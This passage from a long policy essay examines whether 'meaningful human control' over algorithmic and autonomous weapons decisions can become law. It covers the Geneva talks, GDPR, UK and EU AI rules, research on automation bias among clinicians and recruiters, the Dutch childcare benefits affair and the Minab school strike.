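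The Pentagon can change the list on its own, which is a different weakness and one that American faith leaders raised with Congress. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 that ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, according to a Washington Post report relayed by the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026). The government had not published a new version by late September.

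### Can weapons law work like "reasonable care"?

Lawyers have a good reply to the complaint about vagueness, because courts apply open standards all the time. In 1837 English judges heard the case of a man named Menlove, who had built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him for weeks that it might catch fire, but he said he would chance it. The haystack caught fire, and the fire destroyed the cottages. His lawyers argued that he had honestly followed his own best judgment. The judges held that this was not enough and that he should have taken the care a man of ordinary prudence would take. Nobody had defined reasonable care for haystacks in advance, but after the case farmers knew more about what it required. Thousands of later cases clarified what it required of drivers, surgeons and manufacturers.

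Crootof thinks imprecision may even be an advantage. States can agree on a broad principle first and work out the details later, as they did when they declared that everyone has a right to life while disagreeing about abortion and the death penalty. An open standard can also survive changes in technology. The law of war already has such standards, including the rule against weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate". That rule is clear in extreme cases and disputed in others, and Crootof expects the same of meaningful human control. A trained and informed person who approves each of a weapon's actions clearly has it, while someone who presses a button whenever a red light comes on clearly doesn't.

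But Menlove's neighbour was alive to sue him, knew where the fire had started and could call witnesses. People on a target list are usually dead by the time anyone could complain. Their families may live in a country at war with the army that killed them. The army keeps its targeting files secret, and foreign courts generally refuse to hear claims against a state for what its forces do in war.

Crootof concludes that a rule on human control would not by itself close the responsibility gap. She describes an operator who makes an informed decision to use a well-tested autonomous weapon, which then unexpectedly does something that would be a war crime if a person had intended it. International criminal law requires wilful wrongdoing, so no court could convict anyone, even though it is clear who was supposed to be in control. She proposes "war torts", under which states would pay compensation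 for serious violations.

Even when a case reaches court, judges may struggle to make a standard precise. In 2011 an international tribunal convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, partly over the shelling of towns. The trial judges had treated shells that landed more than 200 metres from a military target as evidence of an unlawful attack, which gave the rule against indiscriminate shelling a numerical threshold. In 2012 the appeal judges rejected the threshold because no evidence supported it, and they acquitted Gotovina.

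Crootof relies less on courts than on legal reviews, in which a government checks whether a new weapon would be lawful before adopting it. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires these reviews, and the British organisation that coined "meaningful human control" is named after that article. If reviewers had to ask whether people could meaningfully control a weapon, their answers would gradually define the phrase. This might work inside one defence ministry, but most governments keep their reviews secret, so other states cannot learn from them, and each government is judging its own weapons.

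The history of landmines suggests that, for weapons, precision may have to come from a second, more specific agreement. Campaigners argued that anti-personnel mines were already illegal because they were indiscriminate. The United States answered that this was not true of "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves. No court settled the argument. In 1997 a large group of states settled it among themselves with a treaty that bans anti-personnel mines outright, which the United States did not join.

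Some writers try to make the demand precise in advance. In *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's university, Cook proposes judging a weapon by time, geography and discernment. A reviewer can measure how long a weapon operates and how large an area it covers, but would need a definition of discernment before testing for it.

### How the Geneva draft lost its prohibition

Government experts tried to write something more specific in Geneva between 2024 and 2026. Their chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" as the talks went on. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 version prohibited the use of lethal autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement".

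That prohibition was dropped. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* treats "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as something armies need when they use autonomous weapons. This comes after several paragraphs that mostly repeat existing law, such as the ban on attacking civilians. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* reports that the chair had moved the phrase from the part about existing law to the part about duties specific to autonomous weapons. This made it look more like a new obligation, which several governments did not want.

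The campaign group Human Rights Watch noticed the missing prohibition, and in January 2026 it asked states to ban systems that inherently lack meaningful human control, "or context-appropriate human judgment and control". It added that how this control was characterised mattered more than the term. This is a sensible response to the argument about wording, because any army can say that it exercised appropriate control, whereas a ban on weapons that people cannot control requires a reviewer to reject such a weapon before anyone uses it. Human Rights Watch also wanted states to restore a deleted sentence that required a weapon's effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using it.

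The group had worried about the term "context-appropriate" for some time. In May 2025, Human Rights Watch told delegates that advocates of cluster munitions used to say armies could fire them safely at tanks in a desert, but that armies had then repeatedly fired them into cities. It argued that the level of human control should determine where an army may use a weapon, whereas the chair had asked how the context should determine the level of control. It also said that the usefulness of a kill switch depends on how much time the operator has to use it, and that limits become less useful the further in advance they are set.

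At the final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the chair proposed reversing the phrase to "control and human judgment". According to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel supported the change because the old order could suggest that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. Pakistan opposed it because "human" now described only the judgment, so a reader might conclude that a machine could control itself. Norway said the old wording was already a major concession.

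Delegates also disagreed about when people must exercise control. The chair's draft let people do so directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" that the attack's expected effects would be lawful. Pakistan pointed out that a commander could satisfy this rule by making the determination in good faith before launch, whatever the weapon did next. Ireland proposed that people keep the ability to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore called this impossible for air defences, which have only seconds to respond to a missile. Norway answered that the Irish wording did not require constant control, but that if the law requires a fresh judgment at some point, someone must be able to apply it to the weapon then. Norway's reading seems workable, because an officer could let air defences fire automatically but would need a way to stop them if an airliner came near.

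The draft also listed practical measures, such as limits on the types of target and on the area and duration of an operation. The International Committee of the Red Cross called them a minimum that applies to every autonomous weapon. Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. Israel wanted armies to use them "where appropriate". Norway praised the chair's introductory sentence as clever because it left open whether the measures were mandatory or optional.

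The Red Cross offered perhaps the most usable account of control. It said the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, and therefore to be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects, but does not necessarily require them to control the weapon directly. An investigator could check this afterwards by comparing what a commander expected with what happened. But this account would not satisfy Leo XIV, because a commander could limit a weapon's effects very well without considering the people it killed.

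On the last day, American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards removed. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays the Washington Post's reporting, says that one would have required humans to review targets selected by AI. 谭 adds that the two countries also removed requirements for systems to operate predictably and reliably and for users to consider ethical factors, and that each brought about ten lawyers. The deletions count against the strongest version of the vagueness objection, because governments do not send that many lawyers to remove wording too vague to forbid anything.

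Another transcript from the United Nations shows that Turkey then said it could join the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard. The group adopted its report by consensus that Friday, according to the chair's later presentation to the United Nations (2026).

### What states agreed in November 2026

The experts' report went to a conference of the weapons convention's 128 member states. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states begin negotiating a binding protocol. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

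*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording of the decision changed in the early hours of 21 November. At about two o'clock, delegates were looking at a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold works for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, which shows in his tone, but JURIST and the Associated Press report the same outcome.

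The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft a text, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty. The Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules at once. The treaty that the Holy See wanted by 2026 will not exist for at least two more years, unless its supporters negotiate one outside these talks, as the opponents of landmines did.

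Better drafting would probably not have changed this result. Russia argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons, and the United States wanted voluntary norms. Neither was asking for a clearer definition so that it could sign. ThePrint reported that in March the chair had described how hard it was to reach consensus even on non-binding elements. Vagueness let reluctant states accept the phrase without changing their conduct, but they were reluctant for other reasons.

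### The word "solely"

Civil law provides a fairer test of whether the demand can become a rule, because the people affected are alive, have lawyers and can challenge decisions in court. European lawmakers also began with a word that looks precise, "solely". The right at issue in the SCHUFA case, Article 22 of the EU's data protection law (the GDPR), covers only decisions based solely on automated processing.

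Data protection authorities tried to stop organisations from avoiding Article 22 by having a clerk click "confirm" on every file. Their guidance, which EU regulators endorsed in 2018, rules out fabricated human involvement and requires "meaningful" oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Whether a decision is based "solely" on automated processing under Article 22 therefore depends on what counts as "meaningful".

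Courts then began to give "meaningful" some content, much as English judges did for reasonable care. Several drivers sued Uber after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the software's findings, and a lower Dutch court accepted this. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. It found that the human review was little more than symbolic, noting that Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers had. Employers therefore need to do more than have reviewers, and may have to prove what those reviewers are able to do.

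The SCHUFA ruling later that year protects people like OQ, but it replaced one question of degree with another. A score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank clearly does so if it refuses every applicant with a low score, but a court would have to decide whether refusing four in five is enough.

In February 2025 the same court clarified what an explanation must contain. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The judges held that she was entitled to learn, in terms she could understand, the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a formula would not be enough. Leo's demand that someone be able to justify a decision is therefore partly law in the EU, at least for decisions made by software.

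A company that breaches Article 22 can be fined up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In 2021 the Italian regulator fined the food delivery company Foodinho 2.6 million euros, partly because its riders could not get a human to reconsider its algorithms' decisions about their work.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 uses the vague word "meaningful" in the rule itself. Under the Act, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using a person's data to evaluate or predict things about them.

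The act does not say how long a reviewer must spend on a file or what the reviewer must see, but guidance supplies some of this detail. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, had already told organisations using AI that reviewers must not apply a recommendation routinely. It said they should weigh the recommendation, consider other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it.

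An inspector applying that guidance to the two imaginary benefits offices would easily pass the northern one, but could hardly call the southern clerk's two minutes per flag meaningful involvement. An office that gave its clerks ten minutes and a one-line reason would be harder to judge, but most open standards have borderline cases like this.

The southern office could still carry on. The same act relaxed the old restriction, so British organisations may now make most significant decisions entirely by machine if they tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, which would matter for a disability benefit. For other benefits, an office that admitted its clerks were a formality would have to provide these safeguards but would not have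 to give the clerks more time.

Parliament therefore defined human involvement better and made less depend on it. This has some merit, because an office with less to lose by admitting that software makes its decisions has less reason to hire clerks who only appear to make them. But a claimant who never asks for a human will not get one, and the people least able to complain may be those whom a wrong decision hurts most.

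The act also lets ministers make regulations that define certain kinds of involvement as meaningful or not. They could use this power to settle hard cases quickly, or to declare that a brief check by their own department's clerks is enough.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act approaches the matter from the other end, by regulating the system before it decides anything. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many of those used for credit, hiring, public benefits and border control. Developers must design them so that people can effectively oversee them. The people who oversee a system must be able to:

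- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop it safely.

Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

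This is much closer to the philosophers' and engineers' accounts of control than "solely" was. A regulator could ask a developer to demonstrate the stop function, or ask an employer for its training records. It would be harder to establish whether a person understands a system's limits, and no developer can guarantee that the person stays aware of over-reliance, since that is a state of mind. Neither article sets a minimum time per decision, so Tomasi's "reasonable and sufficient time" would have to count as part of "support".

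The lawmakers were exact in one place. If a system identifies someone remotely by their face or another physical feature, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. An inspector can confirm how many people verified a match. But national or EU lawmakers can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider the requirement disproportionate, and a false match in those areas could deprive someone of their freedom.

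Article 14 is not yet enforceable. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. They did so partly because standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would show companies how to comply. Vagueness is a problem here even when everyone accepts the goal, because a company cannot easily build "effective oversight" until somebody describes it in more detail.

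Once the duties apply, companies that breach them will face fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of turnover. Each member state may decide how far to fine its own public bodies, so a benefits office could have the same duties as a bank but face a much smaller fine.

### Which parts are now duties?

The law has gone furthest on accountability for civil decisions. If software refuses someone a loan in the EU or Britain, they can often demand an explanation, argue their case and have a human reconsider the decision, and a regulator can punish an organisation that doesn't comply. This covers much of what Leo asks for in paragraph 105 of the encyclical. The person can usually hold an organisation responsible rather than a named official, which is probably enough for a lawsuit but less than Leo wants.

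The law only partly meets his demand for redress. The GDPR lets people claim compensation when a breach of its rules harms them. If a decision to refuse a benefit is lawful but mistaken, the claimant may win the benefit on appeal and still get nothing for the weeks she spent without money.

The demand that a person make the initial decision is weaker in law. The EU keeps it as a rule with broad exceptions, while Britain has largely replaced it with a right to ask for human intervention afterwards. No legislature has tried to require mercy, although a right to make representations to someone who can change the decision at least gives that person a chance to show it. Public discussion of the values built into AI systems is still almost entirely something people urge rather than something the law requires.

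The enforceable rules for weapons are the long-standing laws of war, which require armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and take precautions. These rules already require some human judgment, as the Red Cross argues. But no treaty requires meaningful human control by name, bans machines from deciding to kill, or obliges an army to keep records from which outsiders could reconstruct how it chose a target. The Pentagon's directive binds American officers only while their superiors keep it in force.

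The EU's new law does not help, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. From December 2027, it will require a trained person with the authority to overrule software that assesses housing benefit claims, but it will not require one for software that draws up a target list.

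## Can people supervise algorithms in practice?

The EU's new duty to assign trained overseers will help claimants only if the overseers notice when the software is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argued that they usually don't, and that requiring oversight can make governments more willing to adopt bad software.

Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, bills and official documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stress that officials may overrule the software, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He then compared these demands with research on how people behave. The first kind of rule protects few people, because a human already makes the final decision in most controversial cases. The second relies on officials overruling software wisely. But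 American judges who received risk scores often detained defendants whom the software recommended releasing, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. For the third, policymakers hope explanations will help reviewers, but in several experiments explanations led people to trust wrong advice more.

Green thinks supervising algorithms is close to impossible. Agencies buy software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its errors. This argument is persuasive when the reviewer has only the data that the software used, but less so when a clerk can telephone the claimant and learn something that was not in that data.

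His second complaint is that officials can promote an algorithm and then shift responsibility to the people using it when problems arise. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics objected. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective became what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone," a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure.

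### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over contrary evidence, leads to two kinds of error. A clerk makes an error of omission by missing a forged payslip because the software didn't flag it. A clerk makes an error of commission by stopping a payment because the software flagged it, even though the tenancy agreement on the desk shows the claim is genuine.

Automation bias arises partly because correcting an algorithm takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions for labelling data. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work, and when they had a favourable attitude to AI. An office therefore encourages automation bias if it makes clerks fill in a form to reject a flag but not to confirm one.

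Another cause is the authority people give to machines. In paragraph 100 of the encyclical, Leo XIV warns that AI's apparent objectivity can make people forget that its answers reflect the assumptions of those who trained it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested a similar effect. They gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, and told some that a person had given the score and others that an AI had. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22% further from the correct mark if they had been told the original score came from an AI. When the score was too lenient, the stated source made no clear difference.

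Experience helps people catch an algorithm's mistakes, but less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. They could check each suggestion against the image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists graded 19.8% correctly and very experienced ones 45.5%.

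A recommendation can also change how much evidence people demand. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), participants who saw no recommendation were cautious about saying yes, while those who saw recommendations accepted weaker evidence. Experts were better at telling cases apart, but their standards shifted as much as novices' did. A fraud office that tracked only its clerks' overall accuracy might miss this change.

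### Doctors with a fallible assistant

Training has not solved the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included evaluating its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Half received the suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three cases.

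In the trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT's suggestions. The group offered sound advice scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, and the group offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The trial had no group of doctors working without ChatGPT, so some of the difference may come from good advice that the second group missed rather than from harm done by bad advice.

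Warnings may help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors took a similar test with a newer version of ChatGPT. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of how far to trust it on each case. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the others. But the ratings came from three other AI models, so they would fail whenever those models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, and the doctor would then have to overrule both ChatGPT and the rating.

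*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors' accuracy with and without AI help. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI system's answers with the sources it cited, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The system helped them correct 110 wrong answers but led them to change 23 right answers to wrong ones.

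Citations accounted for much of the difference. When doctors were right and the AI was wrong, they stuck with their answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, but the difference is very large. It complicates the idea that reviewers need to see a system's grounds, because the grounds can mislead them too. A clerk probably needs some evidence that the software did not select.

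### Recruiters and lenders

Discrimination is often harder to spot than a wrong diagnosis, because no single decision proves it. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals would prevent it. Most of the team worked at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service.

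Researchers first asked 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to add up numbers under time pressure and to play a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. These people became the "applicants", so the researchers knew who had worked hard or repaid. In 2023 they recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals, who each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned more if they chose well. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 received recommendations from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received recommendations from a "generic" program that used both and favoured men and Germans.

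The researchers told the last group that relying on the generic program might lead them to discriminate, but this group followed it as often as the others followed the fair program. Professionals who worked alone tended to prefer women. With the fair program they showed no preference for either sex, and with the generic one they preferred men. The generic program also led them to discriminate against Italians.

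The professionals picked up the program's prejudices even though they rejected much of its advice. Even when the program gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine, rather than automation bias.

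In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the algorithm. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that individual oversight is not enough and recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Real recruiters have more at stake than a few euros, so they might be more careful than these participants, but also more anxious to please their employers.

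### Reviewers who use their judgment

Other evidence is more favorable to human reviewers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks that resembled their work. Some of the evidence for automation bias may therefore show only that people paid by the task don't check carefully.

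The best counterexample comes from child protection, where workers must decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. In a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681, Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) gave some workers an algorithm's estimate of the risk. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%, and the agency investigated Black children less. The workers did not follow the scores mechanically, and notes from their discussions suggest that the algorithm drew their attention to other information. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026, *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*) read transcripts of child welfare workers' discussions and found that the workers ignored middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones.

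These workers discussed cases with colleagues and had more information than a score, which may be why they did better. But reviewers who think for themselves can still respond to software in ways that the people who introduced it didn't expect. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, studied caseworkers at public employment agencies who received predictions of how long each job seeker would be out of work. Managers wanted them to spend more effort on people at risk of long unemployment. The caseworkers changed what they did, but not as the managers intended.

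Green's conclusion is therefore too strong as a general rule, but it is a sensible starting assumption because an office cannot tell from a job description whether its reviewers will behave like the child protection workers or the recruiters.

### Loss of skill

Supervision can also get worse over time. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation takes away the practice people need to step in when it fails. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 lacked this practice.

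Evidence that people lose skills by working with AI is still limited. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees may not learn to generate their own diagnoses, but relies partly on opinion pieces and surveys. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported more direct evidence from colonoscopies at four Polish centres. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they performed without AI afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the fall.

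A benefits office would have a similar problem once most of its clerks had never assessed a claim without seeing an algorithm's flag. It could have them decide some claims without the algorithm, which takes longer, or hide the score from them, as Britain does for benefit advances.

### Checking 1,170 flags

Some of the difficulty is arithmetic. Suppose an office receives 20,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. Its software catches 180 of the frauds and wrongly flags 990 of the 19,800 honest claims, or 5%. That sounds like good software. But honest claims are so much more common that most of the flags are wrong:

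180 ÷ (180 + 990) ≈ 15%

Suppose a clerk now reviews all 1,170 flags, upholds every correct one, and overturns 297 (30%) of the 990 wrong ones. The other 693 innocent people are still accused, and about four in five of the accusations she upholds are false.

She rejected a quarter of all flags, so she did not appear to be approving them automatically, and she missed none of the frauds that the software found. A minister who saw only those figures in an annual report might think the safeguard was working.

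She would need 39 hours, about a working week, to spend two minutes on each flag, and 585 hours, or fifteen weeks, to spend thirty minutes on each. The office would have to pay for the extra fourteen weeks without knowing how many more mistakes she would catch, because more time helps only if she can use it to find new evidence.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents can receive a childcare allowance, which the tax authority pays in advance and checks later. From 2013 the authority used a model that gave applications a risk score, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand. But Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that they received no information about why the model had chosen a file. They therefore could not judge the grounds for the flag.

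The consequences were ruinous for many parents. Officials often demanded a whole year's allowance back over a small fault, such as a missing signature or an unpaid parental contribution. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. Officials refused ordinary repayment plans to parents they accused of intent or gross negligence. The government eventually recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims.

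Software caused only part of this. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the agency that arranged the childcare, and people made and applied the all-or-nothing repayment rule. Better reviewers at the first stage would have spared some families, but the rule would still have ruined others over a missing signature.

Other people could have corrected the authority. In March 2017 one of its own lawyers, Sandra Palmen, advised that it had acted wrongly in a large group of cases and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not act on the advice. That August the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of the same group. Parents could also go to court, but the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December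 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

In Dutch experiments, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human AI interactions in public sector decision making* found that people overrode algorithmic advice when the evidence contradicted it, but were more willing to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. This pattern did not appear when the test was repeated with civil servants shortly after the scandal. The researchers thought the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, reviewers can learn to guard against it, though these officials learned from a scandal that had done great harm.

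Governments still point to human reviewers as reassurance. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines the public register entry for Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for benefits. According to the entry, caseworkers have the final say. The paper calls this assurance "comforting but shaky" because caseworkers may treat the tool's output as neutral and managers may encourage them to do so. It identifies ways the safeguard could fail but does not show that anyone wrongly lost a benefit.

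### Maven and the school in Minab

In war, outsiders can rarely check how well anyone supervised the software. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit a girls' primary school in Minab. Калинин (2026) reports in *Провал разведки и технологий*, an article in the Ukrainian magazine Focus, that at least 123 children were killed. A UN mission counted 157 total deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

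American forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System software to help find and choose targets. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven had helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. This average doesn't measure how long anyone considered each target, because many officers can work at once and planners may have prepared some targets long before.

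Journalists have reported several possible causes. According to Калинин, Bloomberg found that the Pentagon had relied on outdated data, satellite images and Maven. EconoTimes says Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Newsweek cited press reports, sourced to American officials, of outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reported in September 2026 that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

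The company's denial and the press reports do not necessarily conflict. Software can work as designed and still recommend a school as a target if its records list the building as something else. It is not publicly known whether that happened in Minab, or whether better software or a more careful officer would have prevented the strike.

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he also believed a human had made the final call. Even if they are right, that does not show how much control the person had, since a human also makes the final call in the southern benefits office. The public would need to know what the person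 saw, how much time they had and whether they could have refused.

The Pentagon's inquiry could answer some of this. It began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The article also cites a CNN report that the military had delayed a review of the intelligence. Members of Congress demanded the results on 13 July, according to Stewart and Ali (2026) in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

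Investigators may already have reconstructed the decision, as Leo requires. But nine months after the strike, the families of the dead could not verify who was responsible.

### Approval before use

Green wants institutions to supervise algorithms earlier, in two stages. First, an agency that wants to use an algorithm would have to justify it in writing. Some uses, including facial recognition by police, would be prohibited. For the rest, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on individual circumstances and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Green would let a good algorithm do most of the deciding when the decision needs little discretion, and have people decide alone when the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is poor. In mixed cases, the agency could use the algorithm only if experiments showed that its staff made better decisions with it.

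In the second stage, the public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does this for surveillance technology. City departments may not use it until the council has discussed it in public and approved it.

The Joint Research Centre's results support correcting a biased program before people use it. Removing gender from the program made recruiters' choices fairer, but warning them about the bias did not stop them from following the program. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* suggests also testing whether reviewers can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system, since a one-afternoon trial would not reveal growing complacency. Digital Government Hub's *Rethinking the Loop* recommends involving people at every stage of a benefits system, from design to deployment,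 and giving them adequate resources.

All this takes months and needs expertise that a small town may not have. The delay can also hurt people. If a city had spent two years approving the child protection algorithm, some children might have suffered injuries that using it sooner would have helped prevent. Democratic approval doesn't guarantee justice either, because voters may like a system that is hard on people they distrust.

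### Fewer and slower decisions

The office with 1,170 flags could set a stricter threshold. Suppose the software then flagged 1% of honest claims (198) and caught 120 of the 200 frauds. The clerk would have 318 flags, and spending half an hour on each would take 159 hours, or about four weeks. If that time allowed her to overturn 90% of the wrong flags, about 20 innocent people would be accused instead of 693.

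Compared with the two-minute system, the office would pay for three more weeks of her time and miss 60 more frauds. If each fraud cost £570, the average British advance, those 60 would cost about £34,000. That seems a modest price for sparing more than 670 people a false accusation, though it would seem less modest if each fraud cost £50,000. The office would also have to test the 90% figure, which is an assumption.

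Managers can also slow the work down by having reviewers form a view before they see the algorithm's advice, which Green reports sometimes helps people make better use of it. This is easy to arrange, but the dermatologists in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues did the same and still gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when a source seemed to support the machine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases where the system is known to be wrong, and making sure that overriding it does not harm their careers. Managers who follow this advice can no longer use files per hour as their main measure of good work.

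An army that slows down may lose a chance to hit an enemy who is about to attack, and its own soldiers may die as a result. Leo's rule against making speed the supreme motive leaves commanders to judge how much risk to their own side to accept.

### Audits and appeals

Random audits would expose the office's problem. The two-minute clerk upheld 873 flags. If investigators thoroughly examined a random 100 of these, they should expect to find about 79 false ones. At three hours per file, this would take 300 hours.

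Audits are much worse at finding missed fraud. The software left 18,830 claims unflagged, and only 20 of them were fraudulent, so a sample of 100 would probably contain none. To measure missed fraud, an office would have to examine thousands of honest people's claims, a considerable burden on both them and the office. In either case, auditors must be independent of the managers who chose the software, and their findings come too late to help people already harmed.

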